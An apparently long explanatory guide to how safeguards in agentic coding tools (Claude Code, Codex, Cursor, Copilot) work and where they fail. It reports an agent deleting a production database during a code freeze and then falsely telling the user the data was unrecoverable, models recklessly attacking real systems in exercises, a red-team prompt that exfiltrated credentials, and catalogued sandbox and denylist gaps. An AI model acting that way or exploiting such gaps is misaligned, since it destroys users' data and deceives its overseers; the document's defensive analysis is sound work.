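# Verifying that safeguards in agentic coding tools work as claimed

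## How coding agents act, and what their safeguards are meant to stop

An agentic coding tool is software in which a language model plans and carries out programming work by reading files, editing them and running commands. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the tool works through it on the developer's machine or on a server, sometimes in dozens of actions. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the tool can do anything they can do from the command line. Vendors therefore add safeguards to these tools, which here means anything a vendor or user relies on to prevent or limit a harmful action.

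The model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are written requests for actions such as reading a file or running a shell command. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out these requests and can refuse them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Safety and permissions make up one of the seven subsystems it describes, and their extent varies widely between harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox on three operating systems.

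### One request, from message to machine

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through a session of four turns. In the first turn, the model requests a shell command to run the project's tests, and three tests fail. In the second, it requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second test run, which passes. The fourth turn is a short text report that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because that turn contains no tool call.

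The first of those calls, the command that runs the tests, can pass through six stages:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message, along with a system prompt (standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model may decline at this stage or choose another action, because of its training or because of an instruction in what it has received.
2. The model emits a tool call that names the command. Nothing has happened on the machine yet.
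3. The harness compares the call with its permission rules and runs any hook, a script that the user or an administrator has attached to this stage. A rule or a hook can block the call outright.
4. If no rule settles the matter, the harness follows the session's permission mode. It may run the command, put it to the user, or put it to a second model. The user or the second model can refuse.
5. The harness starts the command as a process on the machine. If a sandbox is active, the operating system refuses attempts to write outside the permitted directories, and a network proxy refuses connections to hosts that nobody has allowed.
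6. The output goes back to the model and the next turn begins. In Claude Code's auto mode a probe first scans the output for planted instructions. It can add a warning for the model, but it does not withhold the output.

When an agent's action reaches another system, that system can also block it. For example, a code-hosting service can reject a change to a protected branch even if the developer's machine allowed it.

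According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode first applies explicit rules, then automatically approves read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory, and sends everything else to the classifier. The edit to auth.ts would therefore go through without classifier review, while the test command would go to the classifier unless a rule already covered it.

Stages 4 and 5 act on different things, the text of a command and the process it starts. Before a command runs, the harness has its text and perhaps a classifier's verdict on it. But a command as short as "run the tests" executes whatever code the test files and their dependencies contain. The operating system limits the process while it runs, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says this limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance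 for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* draws the same conclusion from the work of the company's AI red team, the staff who attack such systems to find their weaknesses. Once a command has started another process, the harness can neither observe nor control that process, whereas operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it was started.

A refused tool call does not normally end the session. The harness returns the rejection to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In auto mode, the rejection includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The log entries after a refusal are worth checking, because the model may try to do the same thing another way in its next call.

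### The main safeguards

Instructions to the model are the simplest safeguard. They include the system prompt, a project file of team conventions such as CLAUDE.md, and remarks in the chat such as "don't push". Claude Code's classifier treats such a remark as a reason to block an action, but the harness does not store it as a rule, and the remark can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

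A permission rule is an allow, ask or deny entry that the harness matches against a tool call before running it. One rule might allow a project's test command, and another might have the harness ask the user before any push to a shared repository. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

An approval prompt lets the user accept or refuse a particular action. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts before file edits and shell commands. By default, Codex prompts when an action needs the network or would go outside the workspace (the current project directory and temporary directories).

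An approval classifier is a model that decides, in place of the user, whether a tool call may run. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md and most tool calls. It does not receive the files and web pages that the tool has read, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. Codex's counterpart, Auto-review, has a narrower scope. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it reviews only actions that already need approval, and actions that stay inside the sandbox run without its review.

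A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network hosts a process can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that version-control commands, package managers and test runners inherit this boundary when Codex starts them. Damage is still possible inside the boundary. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, gives the example of altered workspace code that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to reduce that risk.

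Network allowlists specify the hosts that commands may contact. Claude Code's sandbox starts with no hosts allowed and prompts the user the first time a command needs a new one. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it argued that both file and network limits are necessary, because without network limits a hijacked tool could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

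Managed settings are configuration that an organisation's administrator sets for all its developers. In Claude Code, a developer's local settings cannot override the administrator's value for an on-or-off setting, such as whether the sandbox is enabled. However, Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges lists from every source by default, so a developer can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. OpenAI applies managed settings to its own use of Codex. Its settings permit only the two sandboxed modes, and its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

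Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides safeguards into those that supervise what an agent does, such as prompts and classifiers, and those that limit what it can do, such as sandboxes and network controls. Anthropic expects every safeguard that depends on a model to miss something, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. Undoing the damage afterwards is only a partial substitute. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but it cannot reverse changes to databases, outside services or live deployments.

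### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) sets out a threat model, which is a list of the ways harm could happen. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager action.** The tool understands the user's goal and goes further towards it than the user would approve. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches"; it listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local copies.
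- **Honest mistake.** The tool misjudges how much an action will affect. It might delete a database that it takes for a test copy, when in fact a whole team shares it.
- **Prompt injection.** Someone plants text in material the tool reads, in order to redirect it from the user's task. A file in a repository might tell the tool to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation".
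- **Misaligned model.** The tool pursues a goal of its own. It might, say, switch off logging so that nobody notices what it does next. That example is hypothetical, and Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this cause in practice.

The first two causes can occur without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, and the three it mentions first are the deletion of remote branches, the upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and an attempt to change the structure of a production database. It attributes all three to overeagerness. Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those. Blocking the action is the remedy for all four causes, and a sandbox that blocks a write does so regardless of what prompted the attempt.

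Prompt injection can come from many sources because a coding tool reads so much that its user did not write. NVIDIA lists malicious repositories and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), a project's recorded history, instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, and responses from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Auditing the connection is not enough, because a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a document that contains hostile instructions.

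An attack can also come through the user, a route the four causes do not clearly cover. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude Code sent the credentials in 24 of them. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no basis for blocking the transfer, since the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented it: a network control that blocks the transfer and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

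### Why the safeguard now often acts alone

When Claude Code launched, it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. In principle, a person reviewed every consequential action, but people paid little attention to these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. A classifier now usually checks actions first. The same announcement reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

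Sessions have also grown longer. Anthropic describes leaving its models to run for hours on large tasks, and the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and receives finished work in the morning. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) present their automated reviewer as a replacement for user approval at the sandbox boundary, and say it has made OpenAI more confident in running long tasks that nobody watches in real time.

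In an interactive session, Claude Code's classifier returns decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows doesn't count toward either limit, so the user finds out about it afterwards, if at all.

The two products start from different defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto, for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, from version 2.1.283 | "Ask for approval" |
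| Who reviews an action that needs approval | The classifier, unless a rule calls for the user | The user |
| Sandbox for commands | Off until a user or administrator turns it on | On, with writes limited to the workspace |
| Network access for commands | No host allowed in advance once the sandbox is on | Off |

Earlier versions of Claude Code start in auto mode only on certain paid plans. OpenAI's Chinese-language help page for Codex, *权限* ("Permissions"), recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, automatic review and full access each appear in the menu only after the user enables that option in the settings. By default, both products let commands read a wide range of files, including files outside the project that may hold passwords or keys.

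The details of how safeguards behave change quickly. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run of Claude Code stops once the classifier has blocked too many actions. According to its current documentation, the run continues and the blocked action is refused. A user who had read only the March description would wrongly expect the run to stop.

A user might leave Claude Code to fix tests overnight and count on the sandbox to keep it inside the project. The sandbox may be off, since someone has to turn it on. It may be on but not apply, because it confines only shell commands and the tool can act in other ways. Or it may apply but have a setting that permits the action the user wants to prevent. The user needs a way to check that a given safeguard is on, covers the action in question and blocks it.

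## The difference between a stated rule and an enforced one

Before testing a safeguard, a user has to establish that it is a mechanism that can block an action, such as a permission rule or a sandbox. A line in CLAUDE.md is a request that the model may or may not follow.

### Two definitions and four questions

A communicated policy is a rule stated to the model, the user or the customer, and it works only if whoever it applies to follows it. Examples include an instruction not to read a secrets file and a vendor's promise not to keep a customer's code. A technical control is a mechanism that allows or blocks an action regardless of what the model decides.

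Neither the wording of a rule nor its location shows whether it is enforced or only stated. Claude Code lets an administrator put instruction text directly into managed settings, and Anthropic gives "Never push directly to main" as an example. Every session on the machine then receives that instruction, and developers cannot exclude it. But the harness will not refuse a push unless the administrator also adds a deny rule to the same file.

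Four questions separate the two kinds of rule:

1. Who decides whether the action goes ahead: the model, a person, a second model, or a program that applies a fixed rule?
2. When does the decision happen: while the model chooses an action, after it has requested one, or while the resulting process runs?
3. Does the rule still hold if the model ignores it?
4. Who can switch it off, and can the agent or the repository do so?

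A rule that fails when the model ignores it is a communicated policy. How much protection a technical control gives depends partly on whether the user can switch it off. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) classes instructions as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as enforced, but adds that a managed policy is the only control the user cannot unset.

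The questions draw on requirements from the 1970s. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. Anderson required it to run on every attempt, to resist tampering, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out design principles that include complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults mean that it refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusing by default because a mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a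 list of prohibitions lets an access through, perhaps unnoticed.

Coding tools partly meet these requirements. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to the tool's own settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. A repository's settings also cannot turn off the sandbox's file limits. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside, unless the user has disabled that option. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could re-enable the option against the user's choice. The sandbox's default list of network hosts is empty, which follows the fail-safe principle, but its broad default read access does not.

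### One rule in several forms

Suppose a team keeps a project's passwords in a single file and decides that the agent must not read it. The team can express that decision in several ways.

| Form of the rule | Who decides | When | Holds if the model ignores it? | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in CLAUDE.md | The model | While it chooses an action | No | Anyone who can edit the file |
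| Ignore file or content exclusion | The product, in the tools and features that support it | When one of those tools asks for the file | Only in those tools and features | Anyone who can edit the ignore file; for GitHub's exclusions, an administrator |
| Deny rule on Claude Code's Read tool | The harness | Before the tool call runs | Yes for file tools and recognised file commands; no for a script that opens the file | Anyone who can edit the settings file that holds it |
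| Read block in Claude Code's sandbox | The operating system | When a process tries to open the file | Yes for sandboxed commands; no for the Read tool | The user, unless managed settings require the sandbox |
| Secret masked by the sandbox | The sandbox and its network proxy | When a command reads the secret or sends it out | Yes for sandboxed commands | The user, unless managed settings require the sandbox |
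| Secret absent from the machine | Nobody has to | Before the session starts | Yes | Anyone who can put the secret there |

Claude Code passes its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to the model as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them strictly, especially if the instructions are vague or conflicting. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. A user can list the instruction files that a session has loaded, but this confirms only that the model received the rules.

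Ignore files and content exclusion vary a great deal between products. A .claudeignore file has no effect in Claude Code, and Anthropic tells teams that have one to move its entries into deny rules. Docker's agent software hides the files named in .gitignore from listings and searches, but its read tool still opens them. Docker provides a separate ignore file for content the agent should not have at all.

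Cursor's *Ignore files* says that Cursor blocks its agent from reading files listed in .cursorignore, but that terminal commands and tools on Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers may still be able to read them. In *Documentation feedback* (June 2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply apparently from Cursor staff said that the sandbox also applies the ignore file to terminal commands run inside it. The user it answered then found by testing that this protection disappeared in a folder that was not a Git repository. A reply in a second thread, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* (July 2026), confirmed this and called it a performance safeguard, because the scan for ignored files could otherwise cover a whole home directory. The user accepted the reason but objected that the sandbox starts anyway, without warning, and asked for it to fail closed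 with an error message. His objection is sound, because a team that had tested the ignore file in one project would have no reason to suspect that it did less in another.

GitHub's content exclusion lets administrators name files that Copilot should ignore. As of August 2026, neither Copilot's command-line tool nor agent mode in editors supported it, according to *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*. On 2 September, GitHub extended it to the command-line tool and the Copilot app for business and enterprise customers, according to *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). That announcement does not mention agent mode in editors, so administrators should check that mode separately. According to the August documentation, exclusion also did not cover symbolic links (file names that point to other files), and an editor might indirectly pass on information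 about an excluded file, such as the types defined in it.

A deny rule makes the harness refuse a call regardless of the model's behaviour. In Claude Code, a Read deny rule covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises as reading a named file. It does not cover a script that opens the file itself, or a search through a whole directory that never names the file. In a user's personal settings, a path that begins with a single slash starts from Claude Code's configuration directory, so a rule meant for a project's secrets folder can cover an unrelated folder instead. Claude Code also accepts a rule that denies its search tool a particular path, but never applies it to a search. Anthropic documents that a mod (an extension that runs inside Claude Code) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't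 use a Team or Enterprise login.

The operating system enforces a sandbox read block by refusing the read when a process tries to open the file, so the wording of the command makes no difference. However, Anthropic states that a read block in the sandbox settings "doesn't stop the Read tool", because the sandbox applies only to shell commands. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside it. The University of Vermont similarly warns its users that a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover the other.

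Claude Code adds Read deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so with the sandbox on, a single deny rule restricts both the file tools and shell commands. If a team blocks a secrets file only in the sandbox settings, the file tools can still open it. If the sandbox can't start because required software is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, but an administrator can make the tool exit instead.

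When a secret is masked, a sandboxed command gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. The command never has the password, but a hijacked agent could still use it to act at those hosts. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file entirely. On Linux, if the user supplies a pattern to locate the secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Masking affects only sandboxed commands, so the Read tool needs its own deny rule. Keeping the secret off the machine makes these mechanisms unnecessary, but the agent then cannot do any work that depends on the secret.

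A team might combine several of these forms and assume that the gaps close. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, examined that assumption for a program that simulates fluid flow. The program includes proprietary files that the compiler has to read, and the agent must not. Roy listed fifteen ways for the contents to reach the agent and compared them with the permission rules and sandbox in his configuration:

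| Covered by | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Roy calls this a failure of complete mediation. He inferred most of it from documentation and the shell's behaviour, and saw only two of the routes refused in practice. The counts therefore describe what one configuration can cover, but are little help in estimating how often an attack would succeed. The uncovered routes all use programs that the rules already permit, including the build.

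Roy's case also shows why teams keep writing instructions. The instruction file was his only mechanism that could express the full rule, because the rule depends on which program is reading the files. The sandbox checks the path, and the permission rules check a path or the text of a command, but neither can distinguish a compiler's read from the agent's. Roy considers a workaround in which a second user account holds the files, runs the build and returns a filtered reply. This approximates the rule, but error messages quote the protected code, and if the filter removes them, the agent can no longer use them to correct its edits.

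### Matching a command and limiting its effect

Many teams write deny rules for shell commands as well as for files. These rules compare a command's text with a pattern before the command runs. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines precisely how this differs from limiting what the command does.

A deny rule is a function r(c, a) that returns true if the rule blocks command c with arguments a, and false otherwise. An operation is a function o: S → S, where S is the set of possible states of some part of the system, such as its files, and o maps the state before a command runs to the state afterwards. The rule depends on the text of the command rather than on what the command changes, and two commands with nothing in common as text can produce the same change.

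A denylist is a set of deny rules. It fully blocks an operation if every combination of command and arguments that would perform the operation matches at least one rule. If only some of those combinations match a rule, the denylist blocks the operation incompletely.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source agent. They studied seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. A language model proposed commands that might perform each operation. A test program then ran each command in a sandbox and checked whether it had performed the operation, for instance by planting a marker in a file and looking for it in the output. Only commands that passed this check counted against a denylist.

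Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that aimed to block it did not do so completely. On average, a list that targeted reading needed 217 more commands to block it completely. The missed commands were mostly ones whose ordinary documentation describes the operation, although Chen and Lin had suspected that list authors miss commands whose abilities are obscure. The missed commands were often less popular, or had several uses, so an author might have left them available on purpose.

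The study infers each list's aim from the commands it blocks, so it would count a list as a failure even if its author only wanted to stop one notorious command. But the search will have missed some commands, so the true share of incomplete lists could be higher. A gap in a denylist also doesn't mean that the action goes ahead, since an unmatched command may still be subject to an approval prompt, a classifier or a sandbox.

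Chen and Lin also assume an attacker who knows the list and controls the agent's commands. An honest mistake is easier to block, because the model usually writes a command in its common form. Anthropic likewise says that a deny rule on a command covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". But even without an attacker, a model whose command is refused tends to try another approach, and its next command may not match the rule.

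Longer lists bring their own problems. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586 to protect just two paths. It still had gaps after the supply of new command names ran out. Four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally no new names, but the last still added 30 rules because 15 commands already on the list had been blocked for a directory but not for a single file. The rule language could not require the same protection for both. A list that long also fails Anderson's requirement that people be able to check the mechanism completely. A sandbox entry that names the file needs no list of commands and applies to any program that runs inside the sandbox, including those its author has never heard of.

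### Two cases in which a statement stood in for a control

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code online. He had told the agent that a code freeze was in force and that it must not change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the application's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin wrote that the product offered no way to enforce a freeze.

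Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and announced work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing code. The freeze had been only an instruction, which depended on the model to follow it. With separate databases, an agent working on the development copy can't change the live data even if it ignores the instruction, because it has no connection to that data. Separation protects only the database, so Replit needed something like the planning mode to enforce the freeze on code as well.

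The second case involved Anthropic's own tests. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

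In Lemkin's project, the model disobeyed a rule. In Anthropic's tests, the models received a false description of their environment because the network control that would have made it true was missing. The description probably made matters worse, since a model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to hold back. A working network block would have contained the models however they interpreted the description. One harmless attempt to reach an outside host before the exercise could have revealed the open connection.

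### Where classifiers fit

An approval classifier combines a technical control with a communicated policy. It is a technical control because the harness enforces its verdict. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the working model cannot run that command by ignoring the decision. But the verdict comes from another model, which uses judgement to apply a written description of what to block. That description is a communicated policy addressed to the classifier.

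If the working model ignores the rule, the classifier, a separate model, can still stop the action. But if the classifier misreads the rule or the situation, the harness enforces the wrong decision just as reliably as a correct one. A remark such as "don't push" can therefore get a push blocked once the classifier receives it, but it is weaker than a deny rule.

Approval prompts work the same way, with a person in place of the second model. The harness holds the action until the user answers, but it does not ensure that the answer is a good one. Users who approve nearly every prompt may not be reading most of them.

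Classifiers can meet only some of Anderson's requirements. The harness can ensure that the classifier runs on a defined set of actions, and an organisation can control who may change the mode. But nobody can analyse a language model completely, so its reliability has to be judged from measured error rates. A fixed rule is better for an action that must never happen, and a team can use both, since Anthropic says that explicit ask and deny rules still apply when the classifier is active. The classifier is more useful for actions that no fixed rule describes well, such as deleting a branch that may not be the one the user meant.

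### What instructions still contribute

Instructions are useful even when a control enforces the same rule. If the model follows an instruction in CLAUDE.md nearly all the time, it will rarely attempt the forbidden action, and the control will rarely have to act. Anthropic reports that models follow specific, concise instructions more consistently, and advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files reduce compliance.

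Fewer refusals also save work. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary research. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one part touched a protected path, but the harness refused the whole line. An agent that has been told which files to avoid can leave them out of such a line. An instruction can also include the purpose of a rule and an alternative, such as a sample file with invented passwords.

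Anthropic advises administrators to block tools, commands and file paths in settings, and to use CLAUDE.md for coding style and reminders about data handling. For a secrets file, it makes sense to do both. The deny rule and the sandbox protect the file, and an instruction in CLAUDE.md helps avoid needless refusals by telling the model not to try to read it. The instruction is least reliable under prompt injection, when the model is also reading hostile text that may contradict it. Good compliance in ordinary sessions is weak evidence that the model will comply then.

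When an agent reliably follows an instruction, it is harder to tell whether the control behind that instruction works. If the agent never tries to open the secrets file, the logs show no refusals, and they would look the same if the deny rule contained a misspelt path. Someone has to attempt the read on purpose to find out whether the rule blocks it.

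## What a security claim covers and whom it makes responsible

Before running a test, a tester has to know which result would contradict the vendor's claim. The claim that Claude Code "runs in a sandbox" is too vague for this, because it doesn't specify which tools the sandbox covers. Claude Code's Read tool, for example, never runs inside it. A tester who asks Claude Code to open a file outside the project and sees the contents may conclude that the sandbox is broken, but the result contradicts nothing that Anthropic has promised.

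### The parts of a testable claim

A testable security claim specifies the asset protected, the adversary assumed, the component, platform and version covered, the configuration required, and the risk that remains. The table lists these parts for Claude Code's sandbox, using Anthropic's documentation from October 2026.

| Part | Question | Answer for Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | What must stay unread, unchanged or unsent? | Files outside the working directory must stay unchanged, and data must not go to unapproved hosts |
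| Assumed adversary | What might cause the harm? | Any shell command the model issues, by mistake or under prompt injection, and every process it starts |
| Component | Which actions pass through the safeguard? | Shell commands |
| Configuration | Which settings must be in force? | Sandbox on, retries outside it off, no commands excluded from it |
| Platform and version | Where, and since when? | macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Linux running inside Windows); since version 2.1.285, a repository cannot turn retries back on against the user's choice |
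| Remaining risk | What can go wrong even if the safeguard works? | Commands can read many files elsewhere on the machine and damage anything in the working directory |

"Runs in a sandbox" then becomes, roughly, the claim that a shell command started by Claude Code cannot write outside the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, or connect to a host that nobody has approved. The claim applies on macOS, Linux or WSL2, while the sandbox is running with retries off and no exclusions. The command can still read many files outside those directories. This claim is narrower than the original but much easier to refute, because a shell command that wrote to any other directory under these conditions would disprove it.

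A safeguard's worth depends partly on the assumed adversary. For example, some deny rules stop an honest mistake but not an informed attacker. Cursor describes its run modes, the settings that determine which actions need approval, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". If its classifier wrongly allows an action, that is the kind of error Cursor has told users to expect.

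Whether a security claim is true can depend on the platform and the date. In September 2025, OpenAI's Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so users there either approved nearly every command or gave Codex full access. Codex now has a native Windows sandbox in two forms. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the stronger one can use separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules, while the fallback isolates the network less well.

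An auditor of Copilot's local sandbox would need a separate claim for each operating system, because the sandbox works differently on each. GitHub promised in June 2026 that it would give "a consistent isolation experience regardless of your operating system", but GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, as of November, lists several differences. On Windows the sandbox needs particular updates to Windows 11. On Linux a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a server on the user's own machine, whereas on macOS a setting can permit this in some configurations. Copilot can hide login credentials from sandboxed commands, but on Windows this requires the user to allow access to the private network as well.

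Cursor's documentation has a similar problem with configuration. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still stated that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. But according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company had made Auto-review the recommended default on 29 May, with version 3.6. In that mode, commands that can work inside the sandbox run there without a prompt, so a user who relied on the older statement would wrongly expect to approve them first.

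### Coverage and defaults

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that pass through a safeguard. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so it initially covers nothing. Even when turned on, it does not cover the file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, or language servers (programs that supply information about code as a developer edits it). On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

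Some tools outside the sandbox are still protected, such as the file and web tools, which permission rules govern. But hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, and shell commands can also leave the sandbox, either as exceptions the user has listed or as retries. A retry needs the user's approval in Manual mode and the classifier's in auto mode. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, it runs without a prompt.

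If a user writes an allow rule to stop prompts for a particular command, the rule also approves that command's retry outside the sandbox. The claim that "the sandbox is on" can also be incomplete, since from version 2.1.216 a user can switch off the file limits and keep only the network limits.

Anthropic publishes all of these limits, so its description of the sandbox is accurate. Shortening that description to "Claude Code is sandboxed" makes it inaccurate. Anthropic tells users who want every component inside one boundary to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program. NVIDIA similarly recommends a sandbox around the whole development environment, including hooks and the scripts that start MCP servers.

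The next table compares the defaults of four tools, as their vendors documented them between June and November 2026. The Copilot column covers the command-line version, and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes what that version can reach by default.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off | On | On for commands that can work inside it | Off |
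| Local MCP servers, once the sandbox is on | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Reads outside the project by sandboxed commands | Broadly allowed | Broadly allowed | Allowed | Selected system and developer-tool locations |
| Network for sandboxed commands | No hosts until someone approves them | Off | Nearly 100 host patterns open | Internet open, local network closed |
| After the sandbox blocks a command | It can run outside if the classifier agrees (auto mode) or the user agrees (Manual mode) | It can run outside if the user agrees | It can run outside if the classifier agrees | It can run outside if the user agrees |

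No column is strictest on every row. Copilot's sandbox covers MCP servers, which the other three leave out, and it blocks most of the user's home directory. But it is off until someone enables it, and its default settings allow internet access and let sandboxed commands read developer-tool configuration, including access tokens stored for package registries. With those settings, the sandbox would not stop a hijacked command from sending such a token to an outside server.

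Codex restricts network access the most. It also recommends a read-only mode when the user opens a folder without version control. The hosts that Cursor's agent can reach without asking are mostly package registries and developer sites, which spares users many prompts. Some of these hosts accept content from anyone, so an attacker could use them to send and receive data. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but by default the agent still reads them without asking.

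Defaults can also differ within one product. The Copilot app and its command-line version have separate sandbox settings, and changing one does not affect the other. The app allows connections to the local network by default, but the command-line version does not. A developer who uses both therefore has two configurations to check.

### NCC Group's review of three tools

Documentation describes where a vendor intends a boundary to be. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026), of the security company NCC Group, looked at where boundaries had failed. He reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they stood in May 2026, examining their permission systems, sandbox profiles, tools and some of their code, and sorted previously reported vulnerabilities into classes.

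Plaskett concentrated on ways for an attacker to run commands on a developer's machine. He left out MCP servers, extensions and cloud agents, and gave little attention to data theft. His review can show how safeguards have failed, but not how often. He also warns against asking the model which tools it has, because its answer may include tools that do not exist, whereas the harness is a reliable source.

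He found that controls could vary widely between the graphical and command-line versions of a tool. Claude's desktop app has a Cowork tab that works inside a virtual machine and a Code tab with direct access to the user's files. The Code tab appears to use the same code as the command-line version. The claim that Claude's desktop app uses a virtual machine is therefore true only of the Cowork tab.

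Cursor based its desktop app on Microsoft's editor VS Code, so the app has inherited some of that editor's design and vulnerabilities. On macOS, Plaskett found that the app's sandbox was on by default and that the agent could write files and run commands inside the workspace without asking the user for approval. Cursor's command-line agent is a separate product, closer in design to Claude Code's command-line version. Cursor's command-line agent asks the user to trust a new folder, which the desktop app doesn't do by default.

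Plaskett lists 29 past cases by title:

| Class | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Action before trust | Code from a repository ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder | 4 |
| Sandbox escape | An agent's action led to code running or files changing outside the sandbox | 6 |
| Missing approval prompt | An action that should have needed approval ran without it | 10 |
| Overwritten settings | The agent could change files that control its own safeguards | 5 |
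| Network control | The tool could contact a host that the user had not approved | 2 |
| Links that open the tool | A link on a web page could pass unsafe input to the tool | 2 |

The counts are a poor basis for ranking the products, because a vendor that publishes more will appear more often. Only two cases concern Codex, and Plaskett identifies both from changes to its open-source code, while most of the others come from published advisories. The largest class does point to a weakness in how the harness identifies "read-only" commands that can safely run without a prompt. Nine of its ten cases concern Claude Code, and most arose from this kind of check. The code for such checks is complicated, and it can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it.

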